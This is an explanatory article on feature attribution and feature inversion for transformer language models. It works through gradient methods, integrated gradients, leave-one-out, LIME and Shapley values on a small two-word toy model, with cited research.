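# Feature attribution and feature inversion: explaining individual predictions of transformer language models

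## What does it mean to explain one prediction of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Feature attribution and feature inversion are two families of methods for explaining what such a network did with one particular text. Attribution scores each piece of the input by its importance to a given output of the model. Inversion takes a vector that the model computed while processing the text and looks for the text or texts that could have produced it. Researchers developed both families in image recognition in the 2010s and now apply them to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

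A fact-checker who gets the verdict "false" from a model has to decide whether to rely on it. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the verdict alone is a poor basis for that decision, because users in high-stakes settings also care how the model arrived at its answer. Following one prompt all the way through helps show what "how" could mean here.

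### One prompt through a transformer

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) ask why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have". The nearest noun, "Impressionists", is plural, but the subject, "report", is singular.

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A real tokenizer might well split "Impressionists" into several tokens, but for simplicity we treat each word as one token, so the sentence has five. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, in a table with one row per token. It also encodes each token's position in the sentence. We write $h_i^0$ for the resulting vector at position $i$.

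These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates for every position and adds them to the vector already there. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, give the step in one line, which in slightly different letters reads

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{att}_i^{l} + \mathrm{ff}_i^{l}$$

The first update comes from the attention block and the second from the feed-forward block. The vector $h_i^l$, at one layer and one position, is an activation. (Models also rescale the vectors before each block, a step that the formula leaves out.)

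Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads running side by side. For position $i$, a head computes a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector from every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into weights $w_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to 1. It then adds up the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight and by a learned matrix:

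$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, h_j^{l-1}\, W_{OV}$$

The attention update is the sum over all heads. It can carry the fact that the subject is "report" to the position of "Impressionists", three places later. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\mathrm{ff} = \sigma(h\,W_{in})\,W_{out}$, where $h$ already includes the attention update.

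Because $j \le i$, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the activation at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) rely on this property in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* to reconstruct a text one token at a time. For example, the activation at "report" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the Impressionists or the weather. The next-token prediction comes from the last position alone, so earlier positions affect it only by shaping that position's final vector, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If "report" is the reason for "has", its influence must therefore have reached the position of "Impressionists" by the last layer.

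Finally, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix, which gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "has", "have" and "was", with logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model picks or samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again. An answer of 300 tokens is therefore 300 predictions, each of which could have its own explanation.

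### One prediction, or the model in general

Someone who has the weights could print every activation and attention weight for the five tokens. The printout would be a perfectly accurate account of how the model reached "has", but it would be useless to a reader. An explanation has to be much shorter than the computation, so it leaves things out. Sun describes explanations as inherently simplified and potentially imprecise approximations.

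The question determines what an explanation may leave out. Luo and Specia distinguish local analysis, which concerns a specific prediction for a given input, from global analysis, which concerns the knowledge or linguistic properties that a model's activations encode. "On this prompt, 'report' pushed up the logit of 'has'" is a local claim, while "This model matches verbs to their subjects even when another noun stands in between" is a global claim and needs evidence from many sentences. A well-known global result in their survey concerns how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a whole class of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue this one with "Mary", and researchers traced most of this ability to a group of 26 attention heads.

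Neither kind of claim is enough to establish the other. A model might have a good mechanism for agreement and still, on one prompt, produce "has" mainly because that word often follows such phrases in the training data. Looking at one prediction at a time can also be a slow way to find a general problem. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a software library for explaining language models, describes an example in which a practitioner debugs an emotion classifier. The words highlighted for individual predictions look sensible, yet several predictions are wrong. Only a comparison across whole classes suggests that the classifier does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and the cause turns out to be that different data sources number the classes inconsistently.

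Attribution and inversion are both local in this sense: each starts from what the model computed on one input.

### The two questions, stated formally

An attribution method explains a number, the target score $F(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is the sequence of input tokens. The obvious candidates for $F(x)$ are the logit of the chosen token and its probability, and they can lead to different attributions. In the earlier example with a three-token vocabulary, suppose that some word in the prompt lowers the logit of "have" from 1 to −1 and changes no other logit. The logit of "has" stays at 3, but its probability rises from 0.84 to 0.94. The word therefore gets credit for "has" if the target is the probability, but none if the target is the logit.

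Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had the same problem when they generated images to score highly for a given class in an image classifier. They maximised the raw class score rather than the probability, because an image can also reach a high probability by scoring low on all the other classes. The library by Poché and colleagues uses logits by default for a similar reason. For the agreement example, a better target is probably the difference between the logits of "has" and "have". The logit of "has" alone also reflects that a verb fits in this place, which isn't in question here. This contrastive approach explains why the model predicts one token instead of a named alternative, and Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a response to this mixing of factors.

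With $F$ fixed, attribution is a map from tokens to numbers:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_T) \mapsto (a_1, \dots, a_T), \qquad a_i \in \mathbb{R}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution score of token $x_i$, its estimated importance to the prediction. This definition leaves open what "importance" means. It could mean how much $F$ drops when the token is removed, or how strongly $F$ responds to a small change in the token's embedding, as in gradient methods. These are different quantities, and much of the disagreement between attribution methods is about which one to compute.

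Inversion reverses the direction. Someone has an activation $h^*$, from a known layer and position, and wants to know which inputs lead there. Writing $h(x)$ for the activation that the model computes on input $x$, the answer is the set

$$\{\, x : \lVert h(x) - h^* \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

that is, all inputs whose activation lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the given one. This is the preimage set, and reconstruction algorithms search for one or more of its members. Some start from a single vector. Słowikowski and Majewski start from a matrix that holds the last-layer activations at all $T$ positions, which is a good deal more to go on.

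At $\varepsilon = 0$, the set contains only texts whose activations exactly match the original's. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under conditions that standard models meet, two different prompts almost never share a last-token activation, so the set almost always contains only the original prompt. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the set may include other texts, which are arguably more informative. If the activation for "A study about the Impressionists" is very close to the original's and the one for "Reports about the Impressionists" is far away, then the activation reflects the subject's number more strongly than the choice of noun. (Whether any real model behaves like this has to be tested.) The definition does not include $F$, so inversion concerns what an activation contains, and a prediction need not use all of it.

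The word "feature" means different things in "feature attribution" and "feature inversion". In feature attribution, the features are the input tokens, which receive scores. In feature inversion, the feature is the internal activation that the method starts from. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for a third thing, a human-interpretable property of the input that activations encode, such as "the subject is singular". Using the words "token" and "activation" instead avoids confusion.

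The double meaning goes back to image classification, where both families of methods began. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball". Simonyan and colleagues obtained a comparable map from one backward pass through the network, by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took a network's internal code for an image and searched for images with nearly the same code, adding a penalty to keep the results looking natural. From the 1,000 numbers just before the final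 softmax, they got five different reconstructions of one photograph, which the network represented in practically the same way. They saw the earlier work by Zeiler and Fergus as examining how a network arrives at an output, whereas inversion examines what information the output preserves. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inverting and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Applying these methods to text is less straightforward, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but words are discrete, with no intermediate steps between "report" and "reports".

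### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Suppose a method highlights "report" as the reason a model predicted "has". Anyone who knows English grammar will probably agree, but their agreement only shows that the explanation matches what a person would have done. The model may have done something else. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

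They illustrate the gap with a fictional system that colours words by their supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result. The explanations are therefore useful, and half the time they are plausible, but they are all false because the highlighted tokens are random and had no special role in the model's decision.

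Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly conclude. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a wrong prediction. When debugging, one wants this kind of explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because any explanation discards information, they argue, no method would meet a strict standard, and it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

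### A model small enough to check by hand

On a real language model nobody knows the right attribution in advance, which makes it hard to see what a method is doing. A model with two possible input words avoids this. Let $n$ be 1 if the word "not" is present and 0 otherwise, let $g$ be the same for "good", and let the target score be

$$F = 2g - 3ng$$

One can read $F$ as the sentiment score of a very short review. "Good" is worth 2 points, and the combination of "not" and "good" costs 3. There are only four inputs:

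| Input | $n$ | $g$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

We can apply inversion even to this model. If we know only the value of $F$, we can tell that the input is "good" when $F = 2$, but when $F = 0$ the input could be either empty or "not".

Attribution is harder. The input "not good" scores −1, but did "good" raise or lower that score? One could say that it raised the score, since the formula gives "good" 2 points and the score drops only when "not" is added. One could also say that it lowered the score, since "not" alone scores 0 and "not good" scores less. Both answers fit the table, and no further fact about the model decides between them.

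The difficulty comes from the product $ng$. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind explanations that highlight important words, without endorsing it: different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This assumption is false here, because the −3 comes from "not" and "good" together. Sun describes methods that also score pairs of tokens. In a fact-checking model, a pair score could capture that a name in the claim matches the same name in the evidence. A method that returns only one number per token must divide the −3 between "not" and "good", and the methods in common use disagree on whether "good" gets a positive or a negative score.

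## What does a gradient say about an input token?

You can measure how much an output depends on part of the input by changing that part very slightly and seeing how far the output moves. A gradient gives this information for every part of the input at once, by listing the rate at which the output changes when each input number changes and the others stay fixed. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so gradient methods start at the embedding. After the model looks up the vector for a token such as "report", the rest of its computation is arithmetic on real numbers, which can change by any amount.

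We write $e_i$ for the embedding of token $x_i$ and $e$ for all the embeddings together. The gradient of the target score for one token is then a vector with as many entries as the embedding:

$$\nabla_i F(e) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the target score back to the input. One backward pass gives the gradients for all $T$ tokens.

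### From a vector to one score

In current models $d$ is often in the thousands, but an attribution needs a single number per token. Suppose that $d = 2$, that the gradient for some token is $(3, -4)$ and that its embedding is $(2, 1)$. There are four common ways to get one number out of this:

| Reduction | Score | Meaning, if $F$ were linear |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | Largest possible change in $F$ if every coordinate may move by up to 1 |
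| L2 norm | √(9 + 16) = 5 | Largest possible change in $F$ if the embedding moves a distance of 1 |
| Mean | (3 − 4) / 2 = −0.5 | Change in $F$ if every coordinate rises by 1/2 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 3·2 − 4·1 = 2 | Amount of $F$ that would disappear if the embedding shrank to zero |

The two norms are never negative, so they show how strongly the output reacts to a token, but not whether the token raises or lowers it. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the L2 norm to trace a political guess by Llama-3.2, a small open model. The logit for "liberal" was most sensitive to "Columbia" in the prompt, and the logit for "conservative" to "the South". To learn whether "Columbia" raises the logit for "liberal", one would have to check the sign of some other quantity or replace "Columbia" with another word.

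The mean is hard to justify. Raising all coordinates of an embedding by the same amount has no particular meaning, and positive and negative gradient entries cancel. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial cue words in the training data of text classifiers. For BERT, an early transformer, the mean was far worse than either norm at identifying these words. They also show that, with the same model and the same film review, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score under the L2 norm, the lowest under the dot product, and a middling one under integrated gradients, the method we turn to next.

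### Three formulas

The plain gradient, usually reduced with a norm, is the simplest method:

$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_i F(e) \rVert$$

It answers the question of how strongly $F$ would react to a tiny change in this token's embedding.

Gradient times input uses the dot product instead:

$$a_i = \nabla_i F(e) \cdot e_i$$

This estimates how much of the target score the token contributes. It treats the slope at the actual input as constant all the way to the zero vector, so it is exact only if $F$ is linear.

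Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline $b$, a reference input that stands for missing information. It moves all embeddings together in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$a_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_i F\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

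Here the question is how to divide the total change $F(e) - F(b)$ among the tokens.

The two-word model $F = 2g - 3ng$ shows how far apart the answers can be. Each word is a single number in this model, 1 if present and 0 if absent, so we can skip the reduction. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial n} = -3g, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial g} = 2 - 3n$$

For the input "not good", both $n$ and $g$ are 1, and the gradient is −3 for "not" and −1 for "good". Gradient times input gives the same numbers, because both inputs equal 1. They add up to −4, although the score of "not good" is −1. The interaction $-3ng$ appears in both derivatives, so the sum counts it twice.

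For integrated gradients we start from the empty input and raise both words together, so that $n = g = \alpha$. The scores are

$$a_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -3\alpha \, d\alpha = -1.5, \qquad a_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (2 - 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 - 1.5 = +0.5$$

These add up to −1, which is exactly $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$.

The attribution to "good" has changed sign. Early on the path, when "not" is barely present, increasing "good" raises the score at a rate close to 2. This rate falls as "not" grows, reaching zero at $\alpha = 2/3$ and −1 at the end. The plain gradient uses only the final value, while integrated gradients average over the whole path, where the positive part outweighs the negative part. The plain gradient correctly shows that more "good" lowers the score once "not" is fully in place, and integrated gradients correctly show that the net contribution of "good" was positive on the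 way from an empty review to "not good".

Programs approximate the integral with an average over $m$ points on the path. With 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the actual input, the toy scores are −1.575 and +0.425. Their sum is −1.15, an error of 15%, and reducing the error to 5% takes 60 points. Placing each point in the middle of its interval would give the exact answer here, because the derivatives change linearly along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check the sum every time and add points if the error is too large.

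### Saturation

Let the score be $F = \min(1, x)$, which rises with $x$ until it reaches 1. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though $x$ is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function, written slightly differently, as their main example against plain gradients. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2 and multiplies it by the distance. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1.

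The gradient also shrinks when the target is a probability close to 1. For a two-class classifier with probability $p$, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ this factor is about 0.01. It shrinks all token scores equally, so the ranking at the actual input stays the same. Along a path from the baseline, however, $p$ changes, and the factor gives more weight to the part of the path where $p$ is near 0.5. This probably explains why Bastings and colleagues found that switching between logits and probabilities made a real difference only for integrated gradients.

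### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for an experiment to show which attribution method is best. In every test they could think of, a strange result could come from the model, the altered data or the attribution method, and they saw no way to tell which. So they instead listed properties that any reasonable method should have.

One of these is sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The plain gradient violates this at $x = 2$ in the example above. Another is implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. For example, $\min(1, x)$ and $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ are the same function, so they should get the same attribution. Gradients satisfy this axiom, but some methods that propagate relevance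 backwards through the layers do not. Completeness requires the scores to sum to $F(e) - F(b)$, and any method that satisfies it also satisfies sensitivity. Two further axioms are that an input gets a score of zero if the function does not depend on it, and that the attribution of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

These conditions still leave a choice of path. If we bring in "good" first and "not" second in the two-word model, "good" gets +2 and "not" gets −3. In the opposite order, "not" gets 0 and "good" gets −1. Both paths are legitimate, and both pairs of scores sum to −1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing under which only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and the last two axioms. To pick one path, they add symmetry, which requires that two inputs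 get equal scores if they are interchangeable in the function and have equal values. According to their proof, only the straight line guarantees this.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacement theorems. One uses completeness, linearity, the zero score for ignored inputs and a monotonicity condition for symmetric inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that every such theorem covers only a class of methods fixed in advance.

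The 2017 paper also mentions another method that satisfies the same axioms, if averages over several paths are allowed. This method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect on the output, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. It agrees with integrated gradients for the two-word model, but not for $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line, whereas the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective". The axioms rule out many bad methods, but I don't think they prove that a given split of the credit is the true one.

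### Which baseline for text?

The baseline affects the scores as much as the path does. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product of two inputs, and the two-word model behaves in the same way:

| Method and baseline | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty input | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from "good" | −3 | 0 | −3 |
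| Integrated gradients from "not" | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A token that the input shares with the baseline always scores zero, because its embedding is the same in both. Each row uses a different baseline, so a score means little unless the baseline is reported with it. The GradientSHAP variant averages over baselines drawn from a dataset. If half of that dataset were "good" and half were "not", the averages would be −1.5 and −0.5, and the score for "good" would again be negative.

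A black picture is an intuitive baseline for images, but text has no obvious counterpart. Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero vector for every token. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents a word with no importance. They also recommend a baseline whose target score is near zero. In a language model, the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have", suits this recommendation better than a single logit, because the difference is zero exactly when the model gives both tokens the same probability. A single logit of zero has no special meaning, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

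The baseline can also be the embedding of a special token: the padding token that fills up short texts, the token for unknown words, or the mask token that replaces hidden words when BERT-style models are trained. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) proposes the mask token where one exists, because the model has learned in training to treat it as a gap. Most decoder models, which generate text from left to right, have no mask token. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that the choice of baseline strongly affected whether integrated gradients picked out the planted cues, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little.

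### Points that correspond to no token

There is usually no word halfway between the embedding of "good" and the zero vector. Sanyal and Ren (2021) object in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that integrated gradients therefore rely on gradients at inputs the model was not trained on.

The two-word model shows why this matters. Consider

$$\tilde F = 2g^2 - 3n^2 g$$

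Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, this function gives the same score as $F$ for all four possible reviews, so no experiment with real text could tell the two apart. But the gradient at "not good" is now −6 for "not" and +1 for "good", and integrated gradients from the empty input give −2 and +1. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because the two functions differ at inputs between 0 and 1. Gradient scores thus depend partly on how a function behaves at inputs that no text can produce. Whether trained networks vary this much between embeddings has to be tested empirically.

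Sanyal and Ren instead use a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the word's embedding, their algorithm picks an "anchor" from among its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the anchor so that every coordinate lies between the word and the baseline. Suppose the word is at $(4, 2)$, the baseline at $(0, 0)$ and the anchor at $(3, 2.5)$. The anchor's second coordinate falls outside this range, so with ten steps the algorithm resets it to $2 - 2/10 = 1.8$ and uses the point $(3, 1.8)$. It then repeats the search from the anchor. The adjustment keeps the path monotonic, which the method needs to approximate the integral, but the resulting points are still not words. On film-review sentences with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real embedding fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. *Uniform Discretized Integrated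 Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another curved path with the same aim.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* addresses a different weakness. The usual path interpolates all the words together, so the intermediate inputs contain no intact sentence. The sequential version interpolates one word at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. For "not good", the scores are −3 and −1, the same as with the plain gradient, and they no longer sum to the change in $F$.

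An older remedy, SmoothGrad, targets noise in the gradient. It adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the gradient, and averages over $n$ repetitions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_i F(e + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input helps when the gradient changes sharply from point to point, but it does little against saturation. For $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$, the average gradient equals the probability that the noise moves $x$ below 1, which is about 0.02 with $\sigma = 0.5$. The noisy points also don't correspond to any token.

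### Gradients on current decoder models

All of these variants remain in use. The library by Poché and colleagues, which covers models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, offers the plain gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, SmoothGrad, and two variants of SmoothGrad that use the squares or the variance of the noisy gradients. By default it multiplies gradients by the input. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language and vision-language models as they run, uses attribution to find the most influential tokens. Integrated gradients was the most reliable variant the paper compared.

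Several newer methods change what the gradient measures. Liu and colleagues point out that a single logit is a poor target when many next words would do, as in translation. They would rather attribute the whole probability distribution. The natural measure of change here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. But that makes its gradient at the actual input zero for every token, since the divergence is at its minimum there. The first informative term is quadratic, and it depends on the matrix

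$$M = W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) W$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities and $W$ the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. Their "Fisher Scope" finds the direction $u$ in which a small shift of the final activation $y$ changes the distribution most, and scores each token by how strongly it can push $y$ that way, $\lVert u^\top \partial y / \partial e_i \rVert_2$. A sister method, "Temperature Scope", uses the length of $y$, which controls how peaked the distribution is. In tests on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the better of these two beat the best of the other gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. Integrated gradients won one, on German–English translation with Gemma-3 4B.

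*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the outputs of the attention blocks instead of the embeddings. It combines this gradient with weights for how well each token's key matches the last position's query. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that linear approximations miss too much of how decoder models work, and add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. In the two-word model, the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 F / \partial n\, \partial g$ is −3 everywhere, which is the interaction between "not" and "good". A method that reports one score per token still has to divide this interaction between the two words.

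Cost often settles the choice in practice. For one output token and a prompt of $T$ tokens, the methods need roughly the following:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher Scope, Temperature Scope | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad with $n$ noisy copies | $n$ | $n$ |
| Integrated gradients with $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ |
| Sequential integrated gradients | $T \times m$ | $T \times m$ |

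The backward pass is relatively fast because it needs gradients only for the embeddings and can skip those for the model's weights. Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass in one example on a single workstation graphics card. At that speed, with steps run one at a time, integrated gradients would take about 2 seconds with 20 steps and 29 seconds with 300. Poché and colleagues report that 5 to 20 gradient computations are typical. For integrated gradients, 20 is the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient, which makes the check on the sum more worthwhile.

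## What does removing or replacing tokens show?

A more direct approach than computing gradients is to remove a word, run the model again and compare the two target scores. Gradient scores depend partly on how the model behaves at points between token embeddings, which no text can produce. Removing a word requires only the model's outputs, so it also works for a commercial model with secret weights if the provider returns probabilities. Unlike gradient methods, it also gives the same scores for two models that agree on every real text.

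### Leave-one-out

The simplest version removes one token at a time:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. A text of $T$ tokens needs $T + 1$ model calls, one for the full text and one for each removal.

The review "not good" scores −1. Removing "not" leaves "good", which scores 2, so "not" gets an attribution of −1 − 2 = −3. Removing "good" leaves "not", which scores 0, so "good" gets −1 − 0 = −1. The gradient gave the same attributions, but only because $F$ changes linearly with each word while the other stays fixed. In a real network, removing a word and slightly changing its embedding can have quite different effects.

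Leave-one-out has trouble with redundant words. Suppose a model scores a review 1 if it contains "good" or "great" or both, and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, removing either one doesn't change the score, so each word gets an attribution of zero, even though removing both would lower the score from 1 to 0. The zeros correctly show that neither word is necessary, but a reader could easily take them to mean that neither word matters. To avoid this, a method has to remove several words at once.

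### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It removes random sets of words, records the target score each time, and fits a linear surrogate model to the results. We write each altered text as a list $z$ of zeros and ones, with $z_i = 1$ if word $i$ is still there. The surrogate is

$$\hat F(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i z_i$$

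and the slope $w_i$ is the attribution score of word $i$. LIME chooses the slopes to minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(F(z) - \hat F(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance between the altered text and the original. Texts that have lost few words therefore count for more, and the width $\sigma$ determines how much more. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of words and then computes slopes only for those. The user chooses the number of model calls, which was 5,000 in a timing example by Ribeiro and colleagues.

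"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. For one post, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and are unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to rely on header words, which its accuracy didn't reveal.

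Two words give only four possible texts, so we can use them all instead of sampling. If we weight them equally, the slope for a word is the average score of the texts that contain it minus the average score of those that don't. For "not" this is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and for "good" it is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. The intercept $w_0$ is 0.75.

Unequal weights give different slopes. If "not good" has weight 1, each single word 0.5, and the empty text 0.1, the slopes are −2.4 for "not" and −0.4 for "good". If the empty text has zero weight, the surrogate fits the other three texts exactly and its slopes are −3 and −1, the same as with leave-one-out. The choice of $\sigma$ can therefore determine whether "good" gets a positive or a negative score.

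### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values, which came up alongside integrated gradients, average a token's effect on the target score over all orders of adding the tokens. We write $N$ for the set of all tokens and $F(S)$ for the target score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The formula is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

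The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. For "not good", when "not" comes first, the effects are 0 for "not" and −1 for "good". When "good" comes first, they are +2 for "good" and −3 for "not". The averages are −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", which sum to −1, the full change from the empty text. For the redundant pair "good" and "great", each word gets 1/2.

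Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected Shapley values to LIME. They observed that several attribution methods, LIME included, implicitly use a linear surrogate of the form above, and they asked which surrogate satisfies three conditions:

- It matches the model's output on the full input (local accuracy).
- Features that are missing from the original input get a score of zero.
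- If the model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall (consistency).

Lundberg and Lee show that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. The theorem assumes that $F(S)$ is already defined when some tokens are absent. They define it as the average output over inputs that share the known features, and call the resulting scores SHAP values.

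An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of tokens, which takes $2^T$ calls. That is 32 calls for the five words of "A report about the Impressionists", but over a million for 20 tokens. One way to approximate the values is to average over a random sample of orders. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee propose, instead fits LIME's linear surrogate with different weights. For a text that keeps $k$ of $T$ tokens, the weight is

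$$\pi(z) = \frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{k}\,k\,(T-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for $k = 0$ and $k = T$, which forces the surrogate to match the model on the empty and the full text. With ten tokens, a text that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a text that keeps five. LIME would give very little weight to a text with one remaining word, because that text is far from the original.

For two tokens, the Shapley values equal the slopes of the equally weighted fit, but for three they can differ. The fit averages a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens, while Shapley values give equal weight to each subset size. For example, if a score is 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a slope of 1/4.

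### What one score per token leaves out

Each set of scores, together with its intercept, predicts the target score for every version of the text. We can compare these predictions with the true values in the two-word model:

| Surrogate | (nothing) | "not" | "good" | "not good" | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.89 |
| Equally weighted fit | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
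| Shapley values | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the share of the variation in the true values that the surrogate explains. It is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. The equally weighted fit has the smallest total squared error of any linear surrogate, yet it misses every value by 0.75. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled texts and reporting it to the user.

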